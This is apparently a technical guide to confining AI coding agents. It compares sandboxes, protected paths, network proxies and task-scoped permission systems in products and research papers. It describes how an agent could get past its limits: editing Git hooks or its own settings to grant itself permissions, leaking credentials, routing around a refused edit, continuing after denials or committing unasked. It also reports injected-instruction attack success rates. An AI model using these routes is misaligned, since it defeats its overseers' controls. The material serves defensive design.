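Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The model can also change files through the built-in Edit and Write tools, which run in the harness and follow its permission rules. Blocking a path in the sandbox doesn't stop the built-in Read tool from opening it, and the sandbox's list of allowed hosts doesn't apply to the tool that fetches web pages. Harness rules are more dependable for these tools than for shell commands, because a request to Edit names its file and the harness can check that name against a list. But these rules are separate from the sandbox's, and a user who configures only the sandbox may assume that it covers everything.

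Other programs that Claude Code starts have no such check on each file and run with the user's full access. These include hooks, which are commands the user sets to run at certain points in a session, and local tool servers, which give the model extra abilities such as querying a database. The servers run outside the sandbox even when the model calls them. Anthropic therefore doesn't consider the shell sandbox sufficient for fully unattended work. It recommends running the whole Claude Code process in the sandbox runtime, in a container or in a virtual machine, so that the file tools, hooks and local tool servers are also confined.

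The other products draw the line elsewhere:

- Codex applies its sandbox to both its built-in file operations and the commands it starts.
- Kilo sends changes from its file tools through a sandboxed process. While its network limit is on, the model can't call tool servers, though the servers themselves may still start and connect outside the sandbox.
- Zed covers the agent's terminal and its tool for fetching web pages. Its editing tool follows separate permission rules, and language servers, the programs that analyze code for the editor, run unrestricted.

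A sandbox restricts the agent's processes while they run, but it doesn't restrict the code they wrote when someone later runs it outside the sandbox. When Ana runs the billing program from her own terminal, any harmful code the agent added has all her permissions. Zed and Kilo warn about this, and Zed suggests reviewing the changes before committing them to the project's history.

### Network limits and credentials

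Anthropic warned that file limits and network limits depend on each other. Because the access keys are readable by default, only the network block stops a command from sending them elsewhere. A command could also get around its limits through some programs on the same computer, which accept requests over local connections and carry them out with wider access than the sandbox allows. Zed therefore blocks sandboxed commands from opening a common type of local connection.

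The simplest policy is to block all network access, but many tasks require downloading a package or reading online documentation. For these tasks, products use a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox. The sandboxed command can reach the network only through the proxy, which connects to the requested host if it is on an allowlist and otherwise refuses the request.

Kilo matches hosts exactly, so permission for `github.com` doesn't extend to `api.github.com`. Its proxy checks the host name of an encrypted connection but can't see what the command sends. Allowing GitHub therefore lets a command do anything the user's GitHub credentials permit, in any repository they cover. Codex has separate settings for network access and the proxy, so turning on only network access gives commands unrestricted access to the internet.

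None of these limits stop the harness from sending data to the company that runs the model. If the agent reads a key, the key becomes part of the conversation and may be sent to that company with the next request. For files that must not leave the user's computer, Kilo suggests running the model on that computer and switching off other integrations that could send data.

A proxy can also let an agent use a credential without seeing it. Suppose the billing agent needs a package from the company's private store, which requires a key. The agent's command sends the request to the proxy without the key. The proxy checks that the store is on the list, adds the key and forwards the request. If the connection is encrypted, the proxy has to decrypt the request to add the key, unlike a proxy that only checks host names. Docker Sandboxes work this way, according to Bisi. In Anthropic's cloud sessions,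 a proxy holds the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and issues narrower credentials for use inside it. Codex's cloud service instead makes secrets available while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts.

Hiding a key prevents an agent from copying it or using it elsewhere, but not from misusing the access it gives. In the PocketOS case, the agent would not have found the token if a proxy had held it. But a proxy that added the token to every request to Railway would also have added it to the request that deleted the database, so the token would still have needed narrower permissions.

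### External sandboxes

Running a whole agent inside a container or virtual machine applies the same restrictions to shell commands and other tools, but it puts the harness and its settings where the agent can change them. In *External sandboxes for coding agents* (November 2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes the reverse arrangement, in which the agent runs on the user's computer as usual and sends its commands to a separate sandbox, which can be on the same machine. Willison argues that this prevents the agent from modifying itself or its immediate environment and makes the boundary easier to audit.

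His company, Prime Radiant, released three prototypes. One runs Linux in an emulator written for WebAssembly, a format that web browsers can also run. The others use Apple's containers and QEMU, an established virtual machine program. All three accept the same command format, so Claude Code, Codex and a smaller agent called Pi can work with any of them.

The user chooses which folders to mount and whether each is read-only or writable. For the rounding fix, Ana could mount `services/billing` as writable and the shared library and tests as read-only, and leave out `services/auth` and her home folder. The agent's commands could then neither read nor change her keys, which is a tighter limit than any of the four products sets by default. The sandbox has no network access unless she allows particular hosts, and its proxy can add credentials to requests as described above.

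In the demonstration with Pi, Willison turns off the agent's built-in tools and replaces them with ones that work through the sandbox. The harness still runs with the user's full access, so a built-in file tool left on would act directly on the Mac. A hook or tool server that the harness starts presumably would too. The sandbox runs commands on Linux rather than macOS, so it can't build a project that only builds on a Mac. Wiesen rejected Windows Sandbox for a similar reason.

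Willison thinks the sandbox helps most with cheaper models and those that run on a user's own computer, because they make more mistakes and are easier to deceive. He thinks the automatic reviewers in Claude Code and Codex appear to work well, but they are specific to those products and depend on a model judging each action correctly. The sandbox enforces the same limits whichever model is in use.

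### How reliable the boundary is

Zed says it designed its sandbox to withstand a determined attacker who controls the project's files, as well as to catch a careless agent. But it cautions that the sandbox relies on operating-system features that have had security bugs, and that Zed's own code may have others. For projects on a Windows drive that the agent reaches through WSL, Zed can't guarantee that every write stays within the permitted folders, although its own attempts to exploit the weakness failed. The editor shows a warning in that case, and Zed still recommends keeping the sandbox on.

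Researchers and developers have found and patched flaws in sandboxes, but Vaughan (2026) reports that some products kept using an outdated sandbox version for more than a year. Users therefore depend on someone to write a fix and on the product's maker to include it.

Even a sandbox without bugs enforces only the policy it receives. Zed gives the example of a user who grants an agent write access to the home folder. The sandbox will then let the agent add a key there that gives a stranger access to the computer.

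## Which files inside the project should the agent be unable to change?

Ana's repository contains files that Git, her editor and her package manager run or read settings from. Those programs work outside the sandbox with her full permissions, so an agent that can change one of these files can control what a program does next. Sandboxes therefore keep certain files and folders, called protected paths, read-only even inside a writable folder.

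OpenAI's *Permissions*, the guide to Codex's access rules, treats writes to scripts, build steps and shell start-up files as sensitive because these files can later run outside the agent's restrictions. The agent can cause harm this way without intending to. For example, if it adds a faulty clean-up command to a script that runs at every commit, the command will run unrestricted the next time Ana commits from her own terminal.

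### Files that other programs run or obey

| File | Program that trusts it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Git hooks, in `.git/hooks` | Git | On a commit, a push or another Git action |
| Git settings, in `.git/config` | Git | When someone uses Git in the repository |
| Editor settings and tasks, in `.vscode` or `.idea` | The code editor | Sometimes as soon as someone opens the project |
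| The agent's settings, such as `.claude/settings.json` | The harness | At the start of a session or at set points during it |
| Instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md` | The model | In later sessions |
| Shell start-up files, such as `.bashrc` | The shell | When someone opens a terminal |
| Folders of executables | The shell | When someone types the name of a program in them |
| Package manifests, such as `package.json` | The package manager or build tool | When someone installs packages or builds the project |

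Hooks are scripts that Git runs automatically, for example to check code formatting before a commit. Docker's *Isolation layers* points out that hooks don't appear in the output of `git diff`, the command that lists changes, so a person who reviews only that output won't see a changed hook.

Shell start-up files and folders of executables usually lie outside the project. But they fall within the agent's write scope if someone starts the agent in the home folder, or keeps personal settings in a repository and asks the agent to tidy them.

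A package manifest lists the packages a project needs, and it can also contain scripts that run during installation. Ordinary source code can run automatically too. Zed warns that the editor's Rust language server runs some of the project's own code outside the sandbox. Tests, build recipes and CI files can also run code, with the added complication that the build check depends on them.

A sentence that an agent adds to an instruction file can change how later agents behave, even though the file is never executed. People seem to give these files little attention. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from 10,008 public repositories. About 10% were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories, and 58% had only one commit, although some of those were new. A mistaken line could therefore spread to other projects and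 stay there for a long time.

### Default protected paths

The table compares the paths that four products protect by default. The entries for Claude Code describe its sandbox for shell commands.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Zed | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git | All of `.git` | Hooks and `config` | All Git metadata | Hooks, `config` and `info/attributes` |
| Agent's settings | `.codex` and `.agents`, if those folders exist | Settings in `.claude`, and `.mcp.json` | Not listed | JSON files in `.cursor` and `.claude` |
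| Agent's skills and custom commands | Any in `.codex` or `.agents` | Those in `.claude` | Not listed | Writable |
| Editor settings | Not listed | `.vscode` and `.idea` | Not listed | `.vscode` and `.code-workspace` |
| Shell start-up files in the project | Not listed | `.bashrc`, `.zshrc` and similar | Not listed | Not listed |
| `AGENTS.md` and package manifests | Writable | Writable | Writable | Writable |
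| Can a setting lift the protection? | Yes, for `.codex` | Only one that turns off all file limits | Not while the command is in the sandbox | No |

All four protect Git hooks, and all but Zed protect the agent's own settings, but otherwise they differ a good deal. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes another agent, whose list of protected files includes Git hooks, shell start-up files and the file of keys that are allowed to log in to the computer. Protecting the key file would prevent the harm in Zed's example of a user who opens the home folder to an agent.

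Claude Code's permission system has a second, longer list. According to Anthropic, it includes `.husky`, a folder where many JavaScript projects keep their Git hooks, and `.npmrc`, which holds settings for a package manager. The sandbox's list has neither, so the sandbox alone doesn't stop a shell command from changing them. VS Code has a similar gap. It asks for approval before certain edits to sensitive files, but Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that this doesn't guarantee protection against changes by commands, and that automatic approval can bypass the request.

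According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox on Linux protects a file that doesn't exist yet by putting an empty read-only file in its place while a command runs and removing it afterwards. If something kills the session first, the empty file stays behind, and Claude Code can't save settings there until the user deletes it.

### The agent's own settings

The harness reads the sandbox's limits from its settings files, so a sandboxed command that could edit those files could change the limits the next time the harness read them. Anthropic warns that such a command could grant itself permissions, or add a hook or tool server that Claude Code would then run outside the sandbox. For this reason, the protection also covers most of the `.claude` folder in the user's home folder, and users can't exempt individual files from it.

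Blocking writes restrains only the agent on this computer, but a settings file can also come from a colleague or a downloaded project. Claude Code therefore ignores certain settings in the project's own files. For example, a project can't turn off the sandbox's file limits or start a session in the mode that skips permission prompts. Ignoring a setting works whoever wrote the file, so it is a stronger defence than blocking writes. The harness can't ignore the user's personal settings, though, because it has to get its limits from somewhere.

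Skills are sets of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for particular kinds of task. They are a harder case because people often ask an agent to write new ones. Cursor leaves its folders for rules, commands and skills writable, which is convenient, but later sessions may follow text nobody has read. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from writing to its skills folder, but its built-in editing tool can still write there under the permission rules, and the user can approve such edits for one session.

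### Committing without write access to `.git`

Git stores each commit, a saved version of the project, in `.git`. `git add` copies the contents of the changed files into `.git/objects` and records them in `.git/index`. `git commit` then adds an object that describes the new version and moves the branch to point to it. If all of `.git` is read-only, `git add` fails and the agent can't commit.

Zed accepts this restriction. Its agent may ask for write access to other folders but not to `.git`, because Zed says the agent could then write hooks that run outside the sandbox. Sandboxed commands can't write to `.git` even if the user approves writing everywhere. A request for `.git` access would look like permission to save some work, but granting it would let the agent run anything. The user can commit through Zed's own Git client or a terminal, which both run outside the sandbox, or approve a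 single command to run without the sandbox. That approval grants even more access than an exception for `.git` would, but the user can see that from the prompt.

Zed's reason applies more to the hooks and settings in `.git` than to the stored history. Claude Code and Cursor therefore protect only the hooks and settings, so ordinary commits work. But an agent that can add to the history can also damage it, as happened to the developer who lost 48,218 files. Users may also not expect the agent to commit. In *Cursor Able to git commit with out user permission in sandbox mode* (2025), a user complained that the agent had made commits inside the sandbox, although `git commit` was not on the user's list of commands that run automatically.

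In Claude Code, Git still stops with an error when a merge or branch switch has to replace a protected file, such as one in the skills folder. The user can then let the agent rerun the command outside the sandbox or run it themselves.

Codex makes the entire `.git` folder read-only, so the agent has to request permission to run commits outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI, either a person or an automatic reviewer decides, depending on the settings. If the request is approved, any hooks run with the user's full access, which is another reason to prevent the agent from changing them.

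Docker offers a way to give the agent all of Git without exposing the user's copy. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* calls it clone mode. If Ana used it for the rounding fix, the work would go as follows:

1. Docker starts a microVM that can read her repository but not change it, and makes a separate copy inside.
2. The agent edits `invoice.py` in the copy and commits the change to a new branch there.
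3. Ana fetches the branch. This brings the commits into her repository but leaves her working files as they were.
4. She reads the changes and merges them if she is satisfied.

Commits from the agent's copy don't include its hooks or Git settings, but they do include changes to `package.json`, so Docker advises users to review the agent's files as they would a pull request from an untrusted contributor. The agent can still read everything in the original folder, including any passwords stored there.

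Another option is to give the agent a worktree (a second working folder attached to the same repository) without the Git data behind it. The agent can edit the files but can't check their status or commit, so the user makes the commit. The user sees each edit immediately, whereas in clone mode the user has to fetch the agent's work to see it. Clone mode seems better for long unattended tasks, since a botched Git command can ruin only the agent's copy.

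### A fixed list or named source folders

If a fixed list of paths is all that's protected inside the writable area, the agent can change any file that a new tool runs or takes instructions from until someone adds that file to the list. OpenAI added `.codex` to Codex's read-only paths while preparing to let projects carry their own Codex settings, according to the note on that code change. At first, the protection worked only on macOS.

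Anthropic's longer list shows how much a vendor has to keep up with, since it includes more than 30 files belonging to shells, package managers, build tools and hook managers, and about a dozen folders. A vendor's list will probably never include a script runner that a company wrote for itself. Anthropic's list also omits `package.json`, presumably because an agent has to change it whenever a task requires a new package.

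The alternative is to make the project read-only and allow writing only in named source folders. OpenAI's permission profiles for Codex support this, because a rule for a particular folder overrides a broader one. If a team adopts a new tool and puts its settings file at the top of the project, the file is already read-only, and nobody has to add it to a list of protected files.

This stricter rule gets in the way of ordinary work:

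- Adding a package changes the manifest and usually a lockfile, which records exact versions. Both are often at the top of the project.
- Package managers and compilers write to folders of their own, such as `node_modules` or `target`.
- Renaming a function that several services use requires edits in all of them.

These blocks at least produce errors. People can then send some output to a temporary folder or add an output folder to the write scope. Adding `node_modules` is risky, since it contains programs that someone may later run outside the sandbox.

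Limiting the agent to named folders also leaves every file inside them open to change. In a repository with several services, each service often has its own manifest beside the code the agent is supposed to edit. The two approaches therefore work best together, with named folders as the main limit and a short list of protected paths within them. A team whose tasks regularly touch the whole project may have to rely on the fixed list and review the remaining trusted files by hand.

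### Protected paths in the billing policy

Ana's policy already limits writing to `services/billing`, `tests/billing` and temporary folders, so the agent can't change the repository's `.git` folder or the settings at the top of the project. Inside the two billing folders, she also wants to protect the billing service's manifest (`pyproject.toml`) and any instruction files, editor settings or `.envrc` files (commands that some shells run on entering a folder).

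She can do this with a permission profile, a feature still in beta. Profiles don't work alongside the older sandbox settings, so she replaces her earlier file with this one and starts Codex in `services/billing` as before:

```toml
default_permissions = "billing"
approval_policy = "on-request"

[permissions.billing]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.billing.workspace_roots]
"~/shop/tests/billing" = true

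[permissions.billing.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"pyproject.toml" = "read"
"AGENTS.md" = "read"
".vscode" = "read"
".envrc" = "read"

[permissions.billing.network]
enabled = false
```

The `extends` line keeps Codex's standard rules, including its protected paths. The next block adds the folder for billing tests, and the four `read` lines apply in both that folder and `services/billing`. The agent can still correct `invoice.py`. If it needs a new package, it has to ask Ana, who reads the change and commits it herself.

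She can test the new rules on her Mac with `codex sandbox`:

```
codex sandbox macos --permissions-profile billing touch pyproject.toml
```

The `touch` command tries to update the file's date, so it should fail.

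## How are the permitted folders fitted to the task?

Ana's permission profile lets the agent write to `services/billing` and `tests/billing`, which is enough if the rounding error is in `invoice.py`. Suppose instead the invoice code gets each line's tax from a shared library function in `shared/money.py`, and that function rounds too early. The agent can read the file and find the fault, but the kernel blocks the edit. The agent can then stop and ask for access, or it can copy the function into `services/billing` and correct the copy. The corrected copy would pass the billing tests, but the original would still be wrong for everything else that uses it.

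Ana could avoid this by making the whole repository writable, but then the agent could also change `services/auth`. A scope fixed in advance must include every file that any of its tasks might need, or it will sometimes block necessary work, yet any one task won't need most of those files. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about agent policies in general: a policy that suits every task is too broad to stop attacks, but one written for a single task is too narrow for the next.

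### One scope for the whole project

The simplest approach is to choose the folders once and use them for every task, as Ana's profile does. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under restrictions, also applies the same levels of restriction to every task. Ana can read and test a fixed scope before the agent starts, and nothing the agent reads later can change it. Her main decision is whether to include the `shared` library. If billing tasks rarely involve the library, leaving it out means only an occasional request for access. If they involve it every week, she will probably add it permanently, which leaves it unprotected during tasks that don't need it.

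*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that fixed rules can't cover every restriction that projects place on coding agents. It examined the agent instruction files in 64 popular repositories and found 1,127 rules that a program could check by observing the agent's actions or the contents of files. Only 26.4% of these rules spelled out every command and path. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on the current task, such as a ban on updating packages without approval.

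Someone who knows the project could therefore write about 90% of these rules just once. But people use instruction files for rules that apply to every task, so the study probably understates how much the right limits vary between tasks.

### One scope per role

A team can also give each kind of work its own permissions. Madatha describes Rel(AI)Build, a control program that works alongside the harness and assigns every agent to one of five tiers:

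| Tier | Intended work | Files it may change | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readonly | Exploring and reviewing code | None | No |
| Scribe | Scanning code and writing documentation | Those in declared folders | No |
| Operations | Git, CI and deployment | Any not on a general denylist | Yes |
| Specialist | Coding and analysis | Any not on a general denylist | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Coordinating other agents | Any not on a general denylist | Yes |

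Rel(AI)Build checks an agent's definition at installation and rejects it if it includes a tool outside the agent's tier. Only the scribe tier has a folder limit. The billing agent would be a specialist because it has to write code and run tests, and that tier would let it edit `services/auth` as freely as `invoice.py`. Adding a folder check to its editing tool would help little, because the agent could still change files through the shell. A team that wants to confine its coding agents by role would have to pair each role with a sandbox profile.

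Madatha tested the checks with 10 altered files, 15 agents that asked for too many tools and 20 forbidden commands or paths. The checks caught all 45 cases, which Madatha stresses were built to be caught. The result shows that the checks work as written, but the test did not measure how much damage the tiers prevent. Some harnesses also do little to enforce the permissions in an agent's definition. Few projects declare any permissions. Madatha found them in 31 of the 6,145 configuration files in the survey described earlier, although the search program was error-prone.

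Roles suit lasting restrictions, such as keeping a documentation-writing agent from ever touching code. A role can't determine whether the billing agent should have access to the shared library, because the agent needs it for one task and not for the next. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that organizations settled for roles because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can work out the permissions each time.

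### A scope derived from the task

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, has a language model write the policy and an ordinary program enforce it. Applied to the rounding error, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The model reads Ana's request and the list of available tools, and writes a policy. The policy might let the agent read the whole repository and edit files in `services/billing`.
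2. The program compares every tool call with the policy and refuses any call that no rule allows.
3. The agent finds the fault in `shared/money.py`. The model proposes a new policy that also allows edits to that file.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. The new one allows an edit that the old one did not, so it needs approval before it takes effect.

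If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that it allows nothing new. An injected instruction might cause the model to propose wider access, but it can't make the solver classify that proposal as a narrowing. The protection then depends on who or what approves the wider policy.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the material the agent reads. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their tasks as before. In these runs, the researchers automatically approved every request for wider access, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of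 the policy updates on AgentDojo were requests for wider access.

On AgentDojo, the policy written from the request alone, with no later updates, cut the rate to 2.5%. That result may not carry over to coding, because AgentDojo's tasks involve banking, travel, office work and Slack messages, where a request to email a particular person nearly specifies the tool and the recipient. A bug report describes a symptom, and finding the file that causes it is a large part of the job. When Do and colleagues adapted Progent to the file operations of coding agents, they wrote the policies by hand for each type of task, so their results don't show that a model can choose the right folders.

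Progent's rules, like others in the harness, apply to the tool call and not its effects, so allowing `make test` also allows whatever the build recipe does. A team could confine the recipe too by turning the derived policy into a list of folders for the sandbox to enforce.

When a follow-up request arrives, the conversation may already contain hostile text that could influence the model that writes the next policy. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that clearing the conversation first would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. They leave open how to change the policy securely without clearing the conversation.

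### Judging each access as it happens

Access can also be fitted to the task without choosing folders in advance. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepts the system calls that an agent's tools make and holds each one until a decision is ready. Fixed rules settle common cases, such as running a trusted system program. For the rest, a language model assesses whether the access is necessary and safe, based on the task, the tool call and the agent's reason for it. The less necessary the access seems, the more certain the model must be that it is safe. The model can extend a permission to a whole folder, so a write scope builds up as the agent works. AgentBouncer could allow the edit to `shared/money.py` even if Ana had not foreseen it.

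Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with ordinary programming tasks and tried to achieve each goal in four ways, from injected instructions to tests that ran malicious code. Of the 340 attacks, 99.41% succeeded against the unprotected agent and 10.59% against the protected one. Without an attack, the protected agent completed 72.94% of its tasks and the unprotected one 71.47%, so the checks didn't noticeably reduce the number of tasks it completed. They added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent per task.

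About one attack in ten still succeeded, whereas a folder limit that works correctly blocks every write outside its list. The six defences Joos and Pradel used for comparison did not include an ordinary folder sandbox. In their opening example, a tool that claims to check a proposed change also deletes a system file. Ana's folder limit would have blocked that deletion if it covered the tool. AgentBouncer seems most useful inside a fixed outer limit, where it can check accesses that the folder list does not block.

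Judging each action separately can also miss an attack whose steps are all acceptable on their own. Hegelich and colleagues tested an idealized policy that was always right about what the task permitted but kept no record of earlier actions. It missed 4 of 12 five-step attacks. Their system, which tracked how information moved between files and agents, stopped all 12, though on a small set of constructed cases.

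### Access that expires

A task may need a file for only a few minutes. If the agent keeps write access to `shared/money.py` after correcting it, a later mistake or injected instruction can still damage the library. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes a system called PORTICO that withdraws such access when its purpose ends. Someone first writes a contract for the task, which lists the files available from the start, those the agent may request, those it may never have, and the events that end a grant. The paper's main example is a timeout setting that has to pass from one module to another, which closely resembles Ana's case. With her files, it would go like this:

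1. The agent starts with access to the billing code and its tests. The contract makes `shared/money.py` available on request and forbids `services/auth`.
2. The agent requests the library file. The request matches the contract, so PORTICO issues a handle, a temporary pass for particular operations on that file.
3. The agent edits the file using the handle.
4. PORTICO runs the library's tests. They pass, and it cancels the handle. The agent can't end or extend the grant just by writing that it has finished.
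5. If the agent tries to use the old handle, PORTICO refuses. The agent still remembers the path but can no longer change the file.

PORTICO controls only tools that go through it, and it must be able to determine what each call will touch. It either blocks shell commands it can't classify or requires explicit approval for them.

Santos-Grueiro ran Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small open model, five times on each of 37 coding tasks, many of which needed a file outside the initial scope. With the narrow scope fixed, the agent completed 21% of the runs. Temporary grants recovered most of the blocked work, raising completion to 87%, and the agent stayed within the contract in every run. With a broad fixed allowlist, it completed 97% of the runs and stayed within the contract in 92%. But the same contract set the limits and defined the violations, so the perfect compliance under temporary grants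 mainly shows that PORTICO enforces the contract it is given.

Another test isolated the effect of expiry by comparing PORTICO with a system that gave the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both systems completed all ten runs. When the agent then tried to read a file whose grant should have ended, PORTICO blocked it all ten times and the comparison system allowed it all ten times. This confirms that the mechanism works, but the test didn't measure how often agents misuse leftover access in ordinary projects.

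The agent finished all 14 tasks in real Python projects without a violation under every arrangement, including full access, so those runs show no safety benefit. In another 42 combinations of task and model, PORTICO succeeded in 31, while a system in which access didn't expire succeeded in all 42. Some contracts ended access too early or gave the agent no way to regain it, and some models didn't request it again.

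PORTICO makes the prediction problem easier but doesn't remove it. Ana no longer has to know whether the fault is in the library, but she still has to consider that it might be when she writes the contract. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long the contracts take to write. For an occasional library fix, Ana can do much the same by hand if she adds `shared` to her profile, runs one session for that change, and then removes the folder. She would need the automatic version only if such requests became frequent.

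### A denylist that kept growing

All these methods try to give one agent the right files. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a case in which two programs need different access to the same file. Roy uses Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow. The agent edits the code, builds it and uses the compiler's error messages to correct its edits. Some source files can contain unpublished research, or methods licensed on terms that let a group publish results but not pass on the methods. If the agent reads those files, their contents leave the computer as part of the conversation with the model. But the compiler has to read them to build the program.

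Roy tried to protect the files partly with a denylist in the harness, in which each rule pairs one command with one path. Over five weeks the list went through four revisions, although the two paths it protected stayed the same:

| Version | Rules | New command names | Command names in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | | 10 |
| First revision | 488 | 118 | 128 |
| Second revision | 540 | 13 | 141 |
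| Third revision | 556 | 4 | 145 |
| Fourth revision | 586 | 0 | 145 |

The last revision showed that the list still had many gaps, even though the number of new names was falling. Fifteen commands had rules for one protected path, a folder, but none for the other, a single file. Nobody had noticed, because a missing rule on a denylist causes no error. Roy now generates the rules from a single inventory of protected paths, so that the folder and the file get the same treatment.

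The denylist also blocked commands that matched no rule. In seven weeks of work, the harness refused 64 requests, and 54 of them were chains of several commands in which only one matched a rule. Typically, the agent asked to delete the old build folder, configure the project and compile it in one line, and the rule against deletion blocked all three steps. Roy classed only four of the 64 refusals under protected files, though the sorting method makes that a minimum, and none of the four interrupted ordinary work on those files. These counts come from one person's sessions, and Roy warns against calculating rates from them.

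Ana limits writing with an allowlist of two folders, which stays the same however many commands exist. The kernel checks each file operation separately, so it doesn't block a whole command line because one part isn't allowed.

### What a path rule cannot express

An allowlist wouldn't have solved Roy's problem either. The agent starts the compiler from its own shell, so both run under the same account and in the same container. Path-based rules can't distinguish which program is reading a file or for what purpose, so the build fails unless the agent can read the file too. The instruction file can include a rule that the compiler may read the file and the agent may not, but it doesn't enforce that rule.

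Roy classified 15 ways the contents of a protected file could reach the agent. The harness rules and the sandbox both covered two of them, the sandbox alone covered seven, the harness rules alone covered one, and neither covered the other five. Roy based this mostly on the documentation and the settings, saw two of the routes refused in practice, and did not try the rest.

Security researchers call this kind of rule purpose-based access control, which allows or refuses an access according to what it is for. Roy recounts that Ji-Won Byun and Ninghui Li described three ways for a system to determine the purpose. It can ask whoever wants access, which requires trusting the answer. It can register a program for a fixed purpose, which fails when the program serves several. Or it can infer the purpose, which is hard to do accurately. A compiler shows the problem with registration because it both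 produces a runnable program and prints messages that the agent reads.

An operating system can detect which program opens a file, but not for what purpose. Type enforcement, which W. Earl Boebert and Richard Kain described in 1985, relies on this by assigning programs and files to categories and listing in a table what each category of program may do to each category of file. Anything missing from the table is forbidden, and an auditor can read the whole table. Linux offers type enforcement through SELinux, but only an administrator can load the policy, and Roy was writing for ordinary users.

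The same limitation affects writing. Ana might want to let the package manager update a lockfile but stop the agent from editing it directly. If the agent starts the package manager inside the sandbox, a folder rule has to allow both or neither.

### A trusted broker

An ordinary user can approximate Roy's rule with a trusted broker, a separate program that runs the build for the agent. The protected files belong to a second user account that the agent can't use. The agent can tell the broker only which version of its code to build. The broker follows a build recipe that the agent can't edit, then sends back a filtered reply.

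The broker has two main drawbacks. First, the build's output can contain parts of the protected files, since an error message often quotes the line that caused it. Protection therefore depends mainly on how strictly the reply is filtered. Second, the broker disrupts the cycle of editing, building and fixing. If it reports only success or failure, the agent has little to work with, but the full message may reveal the line the broker is supposed to hide. A person also has to maintain the recipe. Roy recommends a broker when the protected files change rarely and are separate from the code the agent edits.

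*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) routes all the agent's file access through a broker, which checks and records every read and write. The agent can't open even its own working folder directly. Direct reading would be faster, but the broker couldn't then check reads of sensitive files. This broker controls what the agent opens, while Roy's also has to control what a permitted program reveals.

### Rules that follow a program and its children

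Zheng and colleagues' ActPlane comes closest to expressing Roy's rule. It enforces rules in the Linux kernel, and these rules can depend on which program started a process and what happened earlier. One rule, for example, blocks a commit unless the tests have passed since the last change to the source code. ActPlane attaches labels to processes and files, and each process passes its labels to the processes it starts, so a rule can deny the agent and everything it launches access to a file.

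For this reason, the rule also stops the compiler. When the agent starts a build, the compiler inherits the agent's label and can't open the protected file. Someone could add an exception for the compiler, but Roy points out that the agent could then run the compiler and read what it prints. A complete solution would have to recognize the compiler when it opens the file, keep the agent from claiming the exception, and limit what the compiler can send back. Roy found no existing system that did all of this.

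ActPlane does better with rules about the agent's own behavior. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 190 recorded sequences of work based on 38 rules from real projects. Some broke a rule directly, some broke it through a script or another program, and some obeyed it. ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8% of them, compared with 45.3 to 48.9% for three systems that check prompts or tool calls. Much of the gain came from telling the agent which rule it had broken and how to comply. When ActPlane only refused the action, the figure was 53.7%. The checks slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% and a demanding build by up to 8.4%.

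Agents can also write ActPlane rules while they work, but only to tighten the limits they started with. The billing agent could start a helper that may write only to `tests/billing`, and the helper could not remove that restriction. Neither could add `shared/money.py` to a scope that excluded it.

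## Who approves an action outside the limits?

The billing agent has found a bug in `shared/money.py`, a file it isn't allowed to change. It can't expand its own limits, so the edit needs approval from Ana, a rule she saved earlier or a second model.

### What an agent does when it meets a limit

When the kernel blocks the edit, the agent can stop and report the fault, look for another approach within its limits, or ask for more access. Codex's approval policy determines whether the agent can ask. Ana's setting, `on-request`, allows it to. Under `never`, according to OpenAI, Codex doesn't stop for approval, so the agent has to work within the limits or give up.

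*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them. The other 720 needed approval, and a reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

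After a refusal, the agent may try another route that the user doesn't want either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a programmer who had refused several requests from Codex during debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusals. A refusal can mean "don't run this command" or "don't attempt this at all", and a Deny button doesn't distinguish them. If Ana refuses the edit to the shared library, the agent may copy the function into `services/billing` instead. Her limits allow that, but she might like it even less. Salerno and colleagues want products to let users rule out a whole approach.

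### Approvals that last

A permission prompt is a request from the harness for a person to allow or refuse one action. The answer can apply to that action only, to similar actions until the session ends, or to every later session through a standing rule in a settings file.

Standing rules can easily allow more than the user intended. Suppose the agent keeps asking to run a Python test outside the sandbox, and Ana, tired of the interruptions, permits every command that begins with `python`. The agent could then use a Python program to edit `services/auth` without asking. An overly broad rule, like a gap in a denylist, causes no error, so Ana may never notice it.

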